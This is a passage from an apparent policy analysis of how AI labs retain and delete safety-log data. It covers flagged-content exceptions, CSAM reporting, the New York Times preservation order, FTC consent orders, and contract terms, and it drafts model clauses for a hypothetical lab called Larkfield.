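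Keeping records flagged by mistake for two years protects nobody, and Larkfield can avoid most of this by treating a flag as a reason for further review. An automated flag would extend storage to ninety days, and keeping a record longer would require a person to confirm signs of misuse and open an investigation. Software can do much of the sorting first. On its internal traffic, Anthropic uses a second stage of automated checks to remove false positives, which leaves about fifty cases a week for its researchers to read.

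Under the earlier assumptions, keeping 5,000 flagged requests a day for an extra sixty days would add 300,000 stored requests. If reviewers confirmed two per cent of the flags and kept those requests for the full two years, that would add another 64,000. The total, 364,000, is about a tenth of 3.5 million.

Retention for investigations also needs a limit, which OpenAI's "reasonably necessary" exception lacks. A long investigation can be legitimate, especially into a state espionage group, but someone should have to justify continuing it. Requiring a new signature every ninety days makes it less likely that data will be kept forever because a case was forgotten. It also helps if the person who signs is not the investigator.

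Notifying the customer is harder, because the customer may be the attacker, or an attacker may be reading the customer's email. Larkfield can routinely provide a monthly count of flagged requests, since the count reveals little about any particular case, and it can withhold details until an investigation closes.

A lab could publish the number of requests it keeps past the normal deadline, and the share that reviewers later clear, so that outsiders can judge whether exceptions are growing. Anthropic already publishes comparable figures for account bans, and a lab could use the same format. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3.3 per cent of the number of appeals. Those figures are a poor measure of mistaken flags, since most flags do not lead to a ban and many banned users never appeal.

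### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US law requires online providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Since 2024, a provider must preserve the contents of its report for one year, and it may keep them longer to help reduce such abuse. A lab subject to this law therefore cannot promise to delete everything after thirty days.

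OpenAI cites the reporting duty to explain why it keeps flagged images even for ZDR customers, but it does not say how long it keeps them. AWS limits the purpose more tightly. Amazon may store and review a flagged input or output "exclusively to determine if it is CSAM", and may then report it.

A good exception also distinguishes between the two ways of finding this material. Hash matching recognises only known images and is seldom wrong. Classifiers are used to find uncatalogued images, and they sometimes flag innocent family photographs or medical images. Anthropic publishes separate figures for the two methods. In the first half of 2026, its classifier led to 2,018 reports, about a sixth as many as hash matching. If a reviewer decides that a classifier was wrong, the lab has nothing to report and should delete the image immediately.

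The lab should keep only the file and what it includes in the report, not the rest of the customer's log. This is also the only exception in which the lab should not notify the customer, because a warning could lead an offender to destroy evidence.

### The New York Times preservation order

The best-known test of a lab's deletion promise came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models without permission, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's records to look for answers that reproduced their work. They also worried that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would delete the evidence.

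On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and all API traffic except that under zero data retention (ZDR). ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt.

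OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within thirty days, but now it had to keep them indefinitely, along with "temporary" chats that users had expected to disappear. The company objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Wang also rejected a ChatGPT user's attempt to join the case and defend the privacy of his chats. OpenAI said it stored the data separately and let only a small legal and security team open it.

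OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. But OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue saving records from accounts that the publishers had identified.

By then, the parties were arguing over a separate set of chats. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations relevant to the case, saying that more than 99.99 per cent were irrelevant. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. In December she refused to reconsider, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

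The sample came from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024. These predated the preservation order, so OpenAI held most or all of them because it ordinarily keeps chats until the user deletes them. For a customer worried about courts obtaining its chats, the normal retention period therefore matters at least as much as legal holds. Removing names also gives limited protection to someone who has described their own unusual illness or lawsuit in a chat.

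### What a lab can promise about legal holds

A contract between a lab and its customer can't override a court order, so the lab may be unable to keep a promise like "we will always delete your data within 30 days." Adding "unless a court orders otherwise" makes the exception too narrow, because US companies must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, even before a judge is involved. Government agencies can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a warrant or other legal process.

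Not storing data is the strongest protection, as it was for ZDR customers in 2025, but it is not absolute. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered the operators of TorrentSpy, a search site for file-sharing, to preserve server data that had existed only in temporary memory. A court could conceivably make a similar order against a lab, so ZDR customers can be more confident that their past prompts are gone than that their future ones won't be kept.

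A lab still controls much of what happens under a legal hold, so it can make commitments that the phrase "as required by law" leaves out. It can promise to challenge an order that is broader than the case requires, to ask the court to exempt business customers, to tell customers quickly unless the law forbids it, and to keep the preserved data away from its safety and product teams. Most importantly, it can commit to a deadline for deleting the data once the duty to preserve it ends.

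### Laws that set minimum periods

Some laws require organisations to keep AI records for longer than thirty days. The EU's AI Act covers both the providers of "high-risk" systems and the organisations that use them. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Providers and users must keep the logs these systems generate for at least six months, if the logs are under their control. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period.

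These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The six-month rule does not apply to every conversation with a general-purpose model. If a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on Larkfield's model, the bank needs its own record of how the tool behaved, though not necessarily of every prompt. Larkfield can still delete its safety log after thirty days, but it should warn the bank not to rely on that log, or the bank could find in month four that evidence it needs has been deleted. Larkfield should give the same warning to US securities brokers, which must keep many business communications for at least three years. If Larkfield sold its own hiring tool, it would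 need a separate log for that product, with a longer retention period.

### Larkfield's retention clause

Larkfield can now replace its sentences about storage and deletion.

> Larkfield will keep each item in the safety log for at least 30 days after receiving or generating it, and will delete every copy, including caches and backups, by day 37. Derived data takes the date of the newest item it came from. Closing an account does not change these dates. If a customer has ZDR, Larkfield will not store content in the safety log except under the exceptions for child sexual abuse material and legal holds. Larkfield may keep data after day 37 only as the table below allows. It will store that data separately, use it only for the purpose of the exception, and delete every copy within seven days after the exception ends. Larkfield will challenge any legal hold demand that it reasonably considers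 too broad, and will ask for business customers' data to be exempt. Staff outside the legal and security teams will not have access to data kept only because of a hold. If a law requires a longer period for a particular product, Larkfield will publish the name of the law, the data it covers and the required period before selling that product. Every three months, Larkfield will publish the figures in the last row of the table. If it keeps more than 1 per cent of a month's requests past day 37 because of flags, it will explain why within 30 days.

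| | Flagged content | Investigation | Child sexual abuse material | Legal hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A misuse classifier's flag | Signs of misuse that a reviewer has confirmed in writing | A hash match or classifier flag; a reviewer must confirm the latter | A binding demand, or a duty to preserve evidence for an expected lawsuit |
| **Approver** | None until day 90; no extension after that without an investigation | Head of safety; head of legal affairs for each 90-day renewal | Trained reviewer | Head of legal affairs |
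| **Amount kept** | The requests that caused the flag, and their answers | Records of the accounts named in the case | The file and the contents of the report | Only what the duty covers |
| **Longest period** | 90 days from receipt | Two years from receipt | One year after the report; deletion at once if a reviewer finds a mistake | Until the duty ends |
| **Notice to customer** | Monthly count | When the case closes, or after one year if that is sooner | None | Within seven days, or within seven days after any ban on notice ends |
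| **Published figures** | Number and share of requests kept; share cleared on review | Open cases and the age of the oldest | Reports, by method of detection | Holds in force and customers affected |

Keeping only the requests that caused a flag usually preserves the earlier part of the conversation, because each API request normally contains the previous messages. The 1 per cent figure is a threshold for requiring an explanation, not a cap on storage. A strict cap could force Larkfield to delete evidence during a large attack, when flags would rise fastest.

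Because the maximum is only seven days longer than the minimum, Larkfield can keep backups of the safety log for only about a week. If a fault destroyed the log and nobody noticed for ten days, the evidence would be gone. Larkfield can accept that risk more easily for a safety log than for files that customers have asked it to save.

The two-year limit on investigations will occasionally be too short. If the police are involved by then, they can ask Larkfield to preserve the data, which then falls under the legal hold column. Otherwise, Larkfield must delete the evidence even if its investigators still suspect someone. ZDR customers give up more protection, since Larkfield keeps none of their flagged prompts and may be unable to reconstruct an attack that used a key stolen from one of them.

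## What FTC consent orders require of companies that broke privacy promises

Larkfield's clauses now cover what it may do with the safety log and when it must delete it, but not what happens if the company ignores them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has long dealt with companies that broke their privacy promises. It usually settles such cases with a consent order, in which the company accepts specific duties, often for twenty years, and risks fines if it neglects them. A lab can adopt many of those duties even if it has broken no promise.

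### When a broken promise counts as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the FTC (2016), a statement, practice or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer in that situation. It must also be material, meaning it would probably affect what consumers decide about a product.

The FTC therefore doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone, or that a customer lost money. This matters for labs because they could easily break a logging commitment by accident. An engineer might connect the safety log to a training pipeline without knowing what Larkfield had promised about the data.

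Materiality should be easy to show for retention terms because they affect what customers do. For example, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's thirty-day retention rule.

Ambiguity is also risky because of how the FTC treats reasonable readings. A reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and a company whose statement has two reasonable meanings is responsible for the false one. Larkfield's staff could have read "after 30 days or when you close your account" the way that suited them, but that would not have protected the company if a customer reasonably read it the other way.

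However, under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, if a company addresses a particular group, the agency judges reasonableness from that group's perspective. The FTC can expect a bank's lawyers to follow a link to a definition, but not expect the same of a teenager using a chatbot. The qualifications a lab attaches to a commitment may therefore protect it more against deception claims involving business customers than against those involving consumers.

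Unfairness is a separate test that doesn't depend on a promise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

### Why a first violation rarely brings a fine

The law firm Faegre Drinker (2021) explains that Section 5 of the FTC Act sets no civil penalty for a first violation unless the company has also broken something more specific, such as an FTC rule or an existing order. The FTC had used another section of the Act to recover money in court, but in April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that this section allowed only injunctions, and reversed a $1.27 billion award against a payday lender.

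The FTC's first case against a company over a broken privacy promise usually ends in an order. If the company violates that order after it becomes final, it owes civil penalties.

The FTC can also seek penalties from a first offender that it has warned with a Notice of Penalty Offenses, which lists conduct it has already found unlawful. The FTC lists the maximum penalty as $50,120 per violation and adjusts it every January. But the earlier findings can't come from consent orders, which resolve most privacy cases, so this power is less useful against a lab than it first appears.

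### Twitter's two cases

The first Twitter case began after hackers got into the company's systems. The FTC alleged that Twitter had misled users about the privacy of their direct messages and protected tweets, partly because it had not limited employees' access to what their jobs required. The order, which became final in March 2011, barred Twitter from misrepresenting how it protected nonpublic information, including email addresses and mobile numbers.

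Two years later, Twitter began asking users for phone numbers to secure their accounts. The government's 2022 complaint, which a compliance software company reproduces in Clym's *FTC Settlement Regarding the Deceptive Use of Information*, gives the number of users who supplied contact details for each purpose:

| Purpose Twitter gave | Users, approximately |
|---|---|
| Two-factor login | 2 million |
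| Recovering a lost account | 37 million |
| Unlocking an account after suspicious activity | 104 million |

Most of these people had little choice, because Twitter could demand a number before restoring full access. Until September 2019, Twitter also used the numbers and addresses for advertising. Advertisers uploaded customer lists, and Twitter matched them against these contact details to decide who saw the ads.

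X Corp., which now owns Twitter, stresses in its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026) that Twitter never gave the contact details to advertisers. If that is right, Twitter's conduct would have been consistent with a promise not to share the data. Larkfield's closed list of uses would have prohibited that conduct, because it restricts how the company uses data internally.

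Twitter disclosed the practice in October 2019, and the Justice Department sued on the FTC's behalf in May 2022. Twitter settled for $150 million, and the FTC announced the settlement along with the new order. The penalty was slightly more than a dollar for each of the 140 million affected users, or about 18 days of the company's 2019 advertising revenue. At $50,120 for each affected user, the legal maximum would exceed $7 trillion, so what a company pays depends mostly on negotiation.

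### Why Twitter's privacy policy was no defence

Twitter's privacy policy disclosed that it used contact information to secure accounts and to show more relevant advertising. In a blog post on the case, the FTC said that broad claims in a lengthy document "do not override more specific, just-in-time statements". Someone who types a phone number under a message about account security relies on that message, and few people will interrupt a login to check the policy for exceptions. The FTC had recently made a similar allegation against CafePress, an online shop that asked for an email address "for order notifications and receipt" and then used it for marketing.

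The California Court of Appeal took a different view of the same conduct in *Yeh v. Twitter* (2026), in which a user sued Twitter for breach of contract. The court held that the policy plainly allowed marketing uses. It also declined to treat the security prompts as creating an implied contract, because the written contract already covered the subject.

The FTC and the court both gave a specific statement priority over a general one. The FTC put the prompt ahead of the policy, and the court put the policy's marketing clause ahead of its introduction, which expressed a belief that users should have "meaningful control" over their data.

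X argues that the California decision removes the basis for the FTC's order. This goes too far, because the court was interpreting a contract, while the FTC considers what impression a company gave its users. The opinion is also unpublished, so California courts generally can't rely on it, and the state's Supreme Court has agreed to review part of the case. According to GMSR's *Yeh v. Twitter, Inc* (2026), the question under review is whether using someone's information for marketing without consent is an economic injury if the person has not shown that they could have sold it. Still, the decision shows that customers may recover nothing even when a company's statement was misleading enough to support a government case.

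Anthropic's consumer documents have a similar mismatch, because the help page describes training on flagged chats more narrowly than the fuller policy does. A user who relied on the help page could make the argument the FTC made against Twitter. The argument would be weaker, because users have to look for a help page, whereas Twitter put its statement beside the box where people typed their phone numbers. Anthropic could avoid the dispute by putting the same exception on both pages.

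### What the 2022 order required of Twitter

The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Twitter begins with definitions and then imposes these main duties:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Statements | No misrepresentation, "expressly or by implication", about privacy, including how Twitter uses or deletes data |
| Data already collected | No advertising use of contact details that users gave for account security before the order |
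| Notice | A message to US users who joined before 17 September 2019 |
| Login | Secure login options that don't require a phone number |
| Programme | A written privacy and security programme within 180 days, with yearly tests and quarterly reports to the board |
| Outside assessment | Every two years, by an assessor the FTC approves |
| Certification | A senior manager's statement of compliance every year |
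| Incidents | A report to the FTC within 30 days of discovery |
| Records | New records for 20 years, each kept for five |
| Monitoring | Sworn answers to written FTC demands within 14 days, and interviews and depositions |

The FTC's order against Twitter covers the company's "successors and assigns", so X became subject to it when Twitter merged into X in March 2023. A lab's customers would want the same words in a logging commitment, because otherwise a company that bought the lab could acquire their data without being bound by the commitment.

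The order prohibits only advertising uses of contact details that Twitter collected before it took effect. This is narrower than the FTC's announcement, which described the order as banning Twitter from "profiting from deceptively collected data". Twitter could collect new phone numbers for both security and advertising if it told users so. An order based on deception mainly prevents a company from lying about what it does, so it still allows the commitment avoidance that Brackin warns about.

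The procedure for new uses of data is the most useful part of Twitter's order for a lab. Before Twitter introduces or changes a product or practice that uses personal information, it must assess the risks. If the risks are material, Twitter must write a review covering the data, the storage period, the notice to users, their consent and any third parties involved. The review must also identify limits on use that follow from the context in which Twitter collected the data. Employees and contractors who handle the data must train on those limits every year and sign a statement that they will respect them. A senior officer, or a team of at most five people, is responsible for every decision to use the data.

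If this procedure had existed in 2013, someone would have had to write down that Twitter had asked for the phone numbers to secure accounts, and a named officer would have had to approve using them for advertising anyway. Such a review can't stop an officer determined to approve, but it makes accidental misuse much less likely and leaves evidence when the misuse is deliberate.

Other parts of the order are weaker than they look. A reportable incident generally involves unauthorised access to, or exposure of, the information of at least 250 users. The conduct that led to the order involved Twitter's own advertising system rather than unauthorised access, so it would probably not have triggered a report. The certifying manager must state that the company has either corrected or disclosed to the FTC every material violation it knows of. Twitter could therefore correct a serious violation without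 disclosing it and still certify.

Twitter's FTC consent order requires it to keep every widely distributed statement about its privacy practices, the material it relied on to make the statement, and any record that would "contradict, qualify, or call into question" its compliance. An AI lab under the same rule would have to keep every version of a page such as Anthropic's data retention page.

### Facebook, Amazon, Everalbum and Blackbaud

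Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of sharing information that users thought they had kept private. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order and the FTC Act. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Facebook, like Twitter, had used phone numbers supplied for account security to target advertising. The new order created an independent privacy committee on the company's board and required Mark Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers to certify compliance every quarter. They face personal penalties for a false certification, which is a much stronger incentive than Twitter's annual statement.

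Amazon paid $25 million in 2023 over its voice assistant, Alexa. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and, when parents asked for deletion, failed to remove written transcripts from all its databases. Amazon had treated a recording and its transcript separately, as a lab might treat a prompt and its summary. Although this was a first case, it brought a penalty because it also involved a specific rule on children's privacy. The order prohibits Amazon from creating or improving its products with data that people have asked it to delete.

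According to the FTC, Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app, misled users about when it applied face recognition and kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite saying it would delete them. The 2021 order imposed no penalty, but it required Everalbum to delete those photos, the numerical face data it had derived without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' images. A company that deleted the photos but kept the models would retain most of what it had gained by misusing the photos.

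This remedy would be far more severe for an AI lab. Everalbum's models recognised faces, and the company had already closed the app. A regulator might hesitate to order the destruction of a frontier language model over a small batch of customers' prompts in its training data. If the prompts entered late in training, the lab could return to an earlier saved version and repeat the last stage, but if they entered during pre-training, it might have to start again.

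In 2020 a hacker stole data about millions of people from Blackbaud, which sells software to charities, schools and other organisations. The stolen data included information that Blackbaud had kept for years longer than it needed, some of it belonging to former customers. The FTC's 2024 order required the company to delete data it no longer needed and to publish a schedule showing why it keeps each kind of data and when it will delete it. The FTC treated the excessive retention itself as unfair, so a lab could face a case for keeping logs too long even if it had never promised to delete them by a deadline.

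### The FTC's 2024 guidance to AI companies

In a blog post of 9 January 2024, the FTC applied these principles to companies that provide AI models to businesses and the public. According to a summary on Inside Global Tech (2024), a law firm's blog, a company may face enforcement if it misrepresents how it uses customers' data or omits important facts about that use. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the agency's position that commitments count "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". On that view, a promise in a launch announcement or on a help page is as binding as one in the main privacy policy.

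Fox Rothschild (2024), a law firm, adds that the guidance warned companies against breaking a promise not to train on customers' data, whether "directly or through workarounds". Training on rewritten prompts would be an example of such a workaround. The FTC also said it would continue to require companies to delete unlawfully obtained data. A related post warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for companies to quietly loosen their terms.

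It is less clear whether the guidance still represents the agency's views. The FTC has since changed leadership and removed much of what it published under its former chair, Lina Khan. Raw Story's *Trump admin raises 'serious concerns' with latest mass scrubbing of gov sites* reports that in March 2025 the agency removed four years of business guidance, including material on AI and on its case against Amazon. Common Dreams reported that the agency deleted more posts about AI that October. But the FTC post on quiet changes was still on the agency's website in May 2026.

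The January post described how the FTC would apply Section 5, but it had no legal force. Section 5 has not changed, and an FTC case against a lab would rest on the statute and earlier cases whether or not the post remained online. If the agency has abandoned the post's approach, labs are less likely to face a case, but their legal duties are the same.

### Doubts about business customers

The January guidance expressly covered AI companies' promises to businesses, and Blackbaud's direct customers were organisations. But the information the FTC protected in Blackbaud's case was mostly about individuals, such as donors. The orders also focus on individuals' information. Twitter's order, for example, defines the protected information as "information from or about an individual consumer".

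An order with that definition would protect a patient's name in a hospital's prompt, but not a manufacturer's secret process or a software company's source code. Many of a lab's business customers worry most about secrets like these. The FTC fits each order to the case, so it could write a broader definition for a lab. But a large company with its own lawyers would still have trouble persuading the agency to use its limited staff on a dispute the company could take to court itself.

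### Slow cases and changing priorities

The FTC reached a settlement with Twitter more than two and a half years after the company admitted its conduct, and almost nine years after that conduct began. For much of that time, the 2011 order was in force and outside assessors were reviewing Twitter's security programme every two years. A lab's thirty-day log would be deleted long before a comparable case ended, along with much of the evidence of how the lab had used it.

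A settlement also leaves the legal argument unresolved. Twitter settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether its security prompts outweighed its privacy policy, and X can still argue in 2026 that Twitter didn't deceive anyone.

X filed its petition in May 2026, asking the FTC to end the order immediately or by the end of the year. Otherwise, the order lasts until 2042. The FTC (2026) took public comments until 2 July and said its commissioners would then vote. They do not appear to have decided yet.

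X says that compliance has cost it nearly $17 million and that the order diverts engineers from AI work at its affiliate xAI. It also cites an outside assessment that found no material violation between May 2023 and May 2025. That finding could mean that X no longer needs the order or that the order is working.

A coalition of twelve states supported the petition while privacy groups opposed it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Senators argued in a letter opposing X, published by Senator Markey's office, that privacy duties "are not optional expenses to be traded away for product development". Villafranco (2026), in *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, objected more generally to the FTC's habit of imposing twenty-year orders, which he said the agency had not seriously reconsidered in decades.

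X also complains that the FTC misused its monitoring powers. In December 2022, agency staff demanded the names of all journalists whom Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, had given access to internal files. The order covers access to users' information, so it was relevant to ask what outsiders could see. Demanding every journalist's name is harder to justify, and the episode shows that an agency can use a broad power to ask questions for purposes other than protecting privacy.

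The opposite risk is that an agency neglects or abandons an order. In December 2025, the FTC cited the Trump administration's AI policy when it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews. That case was not about privacy, but X relies on the same policy in its petition. Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* reports that the Supreme Court ended the commissioners' independence from the president in June 2026. How much a lab has to fear from the FTC may now depend more on whether it is on good terms with the White House.

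Companies also dispute who can change an order. When X asked a federal judge to end or modify its order, he ruled that he lacked the authority, according to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Scrap X Corp. Deal With FTC Over Ad-Targeting Snafu*. Meta, Facebook's parent company, argues that only a court, not the FTC, has authority over its own $5 billion settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

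The FTC remains active in data protection. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, among them OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how the companies use what people tell the chatbots. The FTC was conducting a study and did not accuse any of them of breaking a promise. In December 2025 it proposed an order that would require Illuminate Education, a school software company, to delete student data it did not need and publish a retention schedule. The FTC used the same remedy against Blackbaud, so its new leadership has kept that remedy, at least for children's data.

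### What Larkfield can borrow

Larkfield already has defined terms and a public retention schedule. It can add the duties that the FTC normally imposes only after a company has broken a promise, and correct some of the weaknesses in those duties.

> Larkfield will publish the name of one senior executive who is responsible for this commitment and does not manage a team that uses the safety log. Before anyone uses, copies or stores the log in a new way, that executive must approve a written review of the data involved, how long Larkfield will keep it, what Larkfield has told customers about it and which clause permits the change. Every year, the executive will publish a signed statement that Larkfield has kept each clause, or a list of every failure it knows of, including those it has corrected. The statement will identify the evidence behind it. An incident is any use, access, disclosure,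 storage or deletion of safety log data that this commitment does not permit, or any failure to keep a record it requires, whatever the cause. Within 30 days of discovering an incident, Larkfield will tell the affected customers what happened, when, which data it involved and what Larkfield has done about it, unless the law forbids this.

The first clause adapts Twitter's review procedure for the safety log. It excludes the head of safety from the role because that person's team has the strongest reasons to want new uses of the log. The certification clause prevents the company from correcting a violation quietly.

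The definition of an incident includes misuse by Larkfield's own staff and systems, which Twitter's order probably did not cover. It also includes missing records, such as the classifier flags that Anthropic failed to record for eleven months. The definition sets no minimum number of affected customers, so Larkfield may have to send notices about trivial mistakes. A minimum of 250, as in Twitter's order, would exclude almost every incident at a lab with a few large customers.

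> **Misused data.** If Larkfield trains a model on safety log data in breach of this commitment, it will stop using and delete that model within 90 days, along with every model it trained from that model or on its outputs. It may return to a version from before the breach. If the breach was accidental and involved fewer than 1,000 requests, Larkfield may keep the models, but it must report the incident and remove the data from its training sets.

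Without the exception for small accidents, one stray prompt could make Larkfield lose its main product, and an engineer who found the mistake would have a strong reason to hide it. The figure of 1,000 is a judgment, and a single request could contain a customer's most valuable secret. The 90 days also give Larkfield time to replace a misuse classifier before deleting it, so customers stay protected.

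> **Records.** For five years, Larkfield will keep every dated version of this commitment and of Larkfield's public descriptions of it, every review and approval, the evidence for each certification, and any record that casts doubt on Larkfield's compliance. These records will refer to safety log data by ID number and will not contain or summarise its content. The 37-day deletion deadline does not apply to these records.

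The last sentence of the records clause is necessary because Larkfield's own definition of derived data is so broad. An approval that refers to a logged request by number is arguably derived from the log, and without that sentence Larkfield would have to delete its proof of compliance after 37 days.

If Larkfield publishes these clauses and breaks them, the FTC can treat the false promise as deception. But a first case would normally end in an order rather than a fine. Because Larkfield isn't already under an order, an executive who signed a false certification wouldn't face the penalties that Zuckerberg would under Facebook's order.

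## Binding the lab by contract and statute, and limiting later changes

Whether a customer can enforce a logging commitment itself, without waiting for the FTC, depends largely on where the lab made the commitment. Larkfield could publish its deletion deadline in a blog post, on a help page or in the standard terms that customers accept online. It could also put the deadline in a data processing addendum (DPA), the part of a contract that governs how a supplier handles a customer's data, or in an amendment negotiated with one customer.

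The FTC can act on a false promise in any of these places. The table shows what else is usually possible.

| Where the promise is | Who can enforce it | What they must prove | What they can get | Can the lab change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | State attorneys general; occasionally a customer | A misleading statement; a customer must usually also show reliance and loss | Usually an order to stop; sometimes damages | Yes, at any time |
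| Help page | The same, plus any customer whose contract incorporates the page | The same, or a breach of contract | The same, or contract damages | Yes, unless the contract fixes the version |
| Public terms | The customer | A binding term, a breach and a loss | Damages up to a cap; sometimes a court order | Usually, after notice |
| DPA | The customer; data protection authorities; in Europe, individuals | A breach of the DPA or of data protection law | Capped damages; fines and compensation under data protection law | At Anthropic, only if data protection law changes |
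| Negotiated amendment | The customer that signed it | The same as for public terms | Whatever the two sides agreed | No, unless the amendment allows it |

### Retention promises outside the contract

Anthropic's thirty-day limit would be hard for a customer to enforce as a contractual promise. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which form part of its business contract, customers agree that the company may retain and review inputs, outputs and other data from its covered models, with no time limit. The thirty-day limit and the tamper-proof record of human access appear on help pages, which the main contract does not list among its documents. The contract also replaces all other understandings between the parties. A customer who complained that Anthropic kept prompts until day 60 would have to persuade an arbitrator that the help page was still part of the agreement, perhaps because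 the word "retain" makes little sense without it.

The contract also requires Anthropic to destroy a customer's confidential information "promptly upon request", except for backups and anything the law requires it to keep. The help pages don't mention this right. Prompts count as confidential information, and the clause has no exception for flagged text. On its face, the clause therefore lets a customer using an older model demand that Anthropic destroy a flagged prompt, even though the help page allows Anthropic to keep it for two years. For covered models the request would probably fail, because the Service Specific Terms prevail over the main contract.

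OpenAI has also moved its time limit out of the DPA. The 2024 version committed OpenAI to keeping personal data sent through the API for at most thirty days unless the law required longer. The version that took effect in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2025) has no such limit.

OpenAI's main contract may fill part of the gap. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI guaranteed that its services would conform "in all material respects" with its published documentation. A customer could argue that this covered the retention periods in the developer documentation. Anthropic's contract has no equivalent guarantee. According to ConductAtlas, a newer OpenAI agreement took effect in January 2026, so customers should check which version their order refers to.

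### Which document prevails, and as of what date

When documents conflict, an order of precedence determines which one controls. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement put the customer's order form first, followed by the service-specific terms, the main agreement and the policies. A customer who wanted a firm deletion deadline could therefore write it on the order form.

Anthropic's order of precedence is less clear. Its DPA prevails over the rest of the agreement, but the covered-model clause supplements the agreement "including the DPA". When a contract ends, the DPA gives Anthropic thirty days to delete the customer's data, except what it needs to obey the law, resolve a dispute or combat harmful use. Lawyers could disagree about whether that deadline still applies to covered models.

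The covered-model clause also "supersedes any modified retention commitments", and gives ZDR as an example. Anthropic would argue that customers who had negotiated those commitments individually accepted the new clause by using a covered model. A customer can prevent this dispute by adding a sentence to its amendment providing that no present or future online terms override the amendment unless both sides sign a document that names it.

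Incorporating a help page into the contract makes it binding, but if the contract only links to the page, the lab can change the promise by editing the page. The parties should attach a dated copy instead. Labs already fix the version for some buyers. In its terms for US government customers, Anthropic attaches the DPA in effect when the order starts, and OpenAI applies its policies as they stood on the agreement's effective date. Under OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, the company also could not materially reduce its indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal claims, without the customer's written consent. A lab could protect a retention period in the same way.

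### Caps, arbitration and the cost of a breach

Suppose a manufacturer pays a lab $240,000 a year and loses $5 million in sales because a reviewer leaks one of its secret processes from the safety log. Under Anthropic's terms, the manufacturer could recover at most the previous twelve months' fees, or $240,000, and might get much less because the terms exclude lost profits. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed claims for lost profits after a breach of confidentiality, but it still capped recovery at twelve months' fees unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or had acted deliberately.

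Anthropic's cap on damages has no exception for deliberate breaches. California law governs most of its contracts outside Europe, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. But the court allowed companies to limit damages for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. To recover more than the cap, a customer would have to show that the lab also violated a duty independent of the contract.

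Both companies send most disputes to a single arbitrator and prohibit class actions. Arbitration is usually private, so when one customer wins, others with the same claim may not learn of it. If a lab keeps 10,000 customers' prompts too long and each suffers $500 of harm, the total is $5 million, but hardly any of them has reason to bring a case alone.

Anthropic's contract also requires the parties to try to settle for 45 days before arbitration. A log kept for thirty days would be gone by then, so the customer should demand on the first day that Anthropic preserve the evidence. The contract does let either side seek equitable relief, such as a court order to delete data, and for a logging promise this may be worth more than capped damages. OpenAI's exception for court orders was narrower and mostly protected its own services and intellectual property.

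Customers also need a way to discover a breach. Anthropic's DPA lets them audit the company's compliance at their own expense, normally once a year, or sooner if there are signs of a violation. The two sides must agree on the scope and dates. OpenAI's 2026 DPA covers only personal data. It allows audits only as far as data protection law requires, and lets the company offer a summary of existing audit reports where the law permits.

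Anthropic promises to notify customers within 48 hours of learning of a security breach, meaning a failure of its security that exposes, alters or destroys personal data. A lab that simply forgot to delete prompts would not have to send that notice. But Larkfield's definition of an incident includes wrongful storage.

Agreed damages, a sum the contract sets in advance, help when a breach is clear but the loss is hard to measure. California courts generally enforce such a sum in a business contract unless it was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it. The sum should therefore resemble an estimate of the customer's costs rather than a punishment.

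A customer also needs to be able to leave without paying for the rest of the contract term. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gave a party thirty days to correct a material breach before the other side could terminate. That works for an overdue deletion, but it is unclear how a lab could correct the disclosure of a secret.

People outside the contract have fewer rights. OpenAI's agreement expressly excluded claims by third parties, such as a patient whose records a hospital had put into a prompt. But for personal data leaving Europe, Anthropic's DPA incorporates the EU's standard contractual clauses, which let the people whose data is transferred enforce many of the protections.

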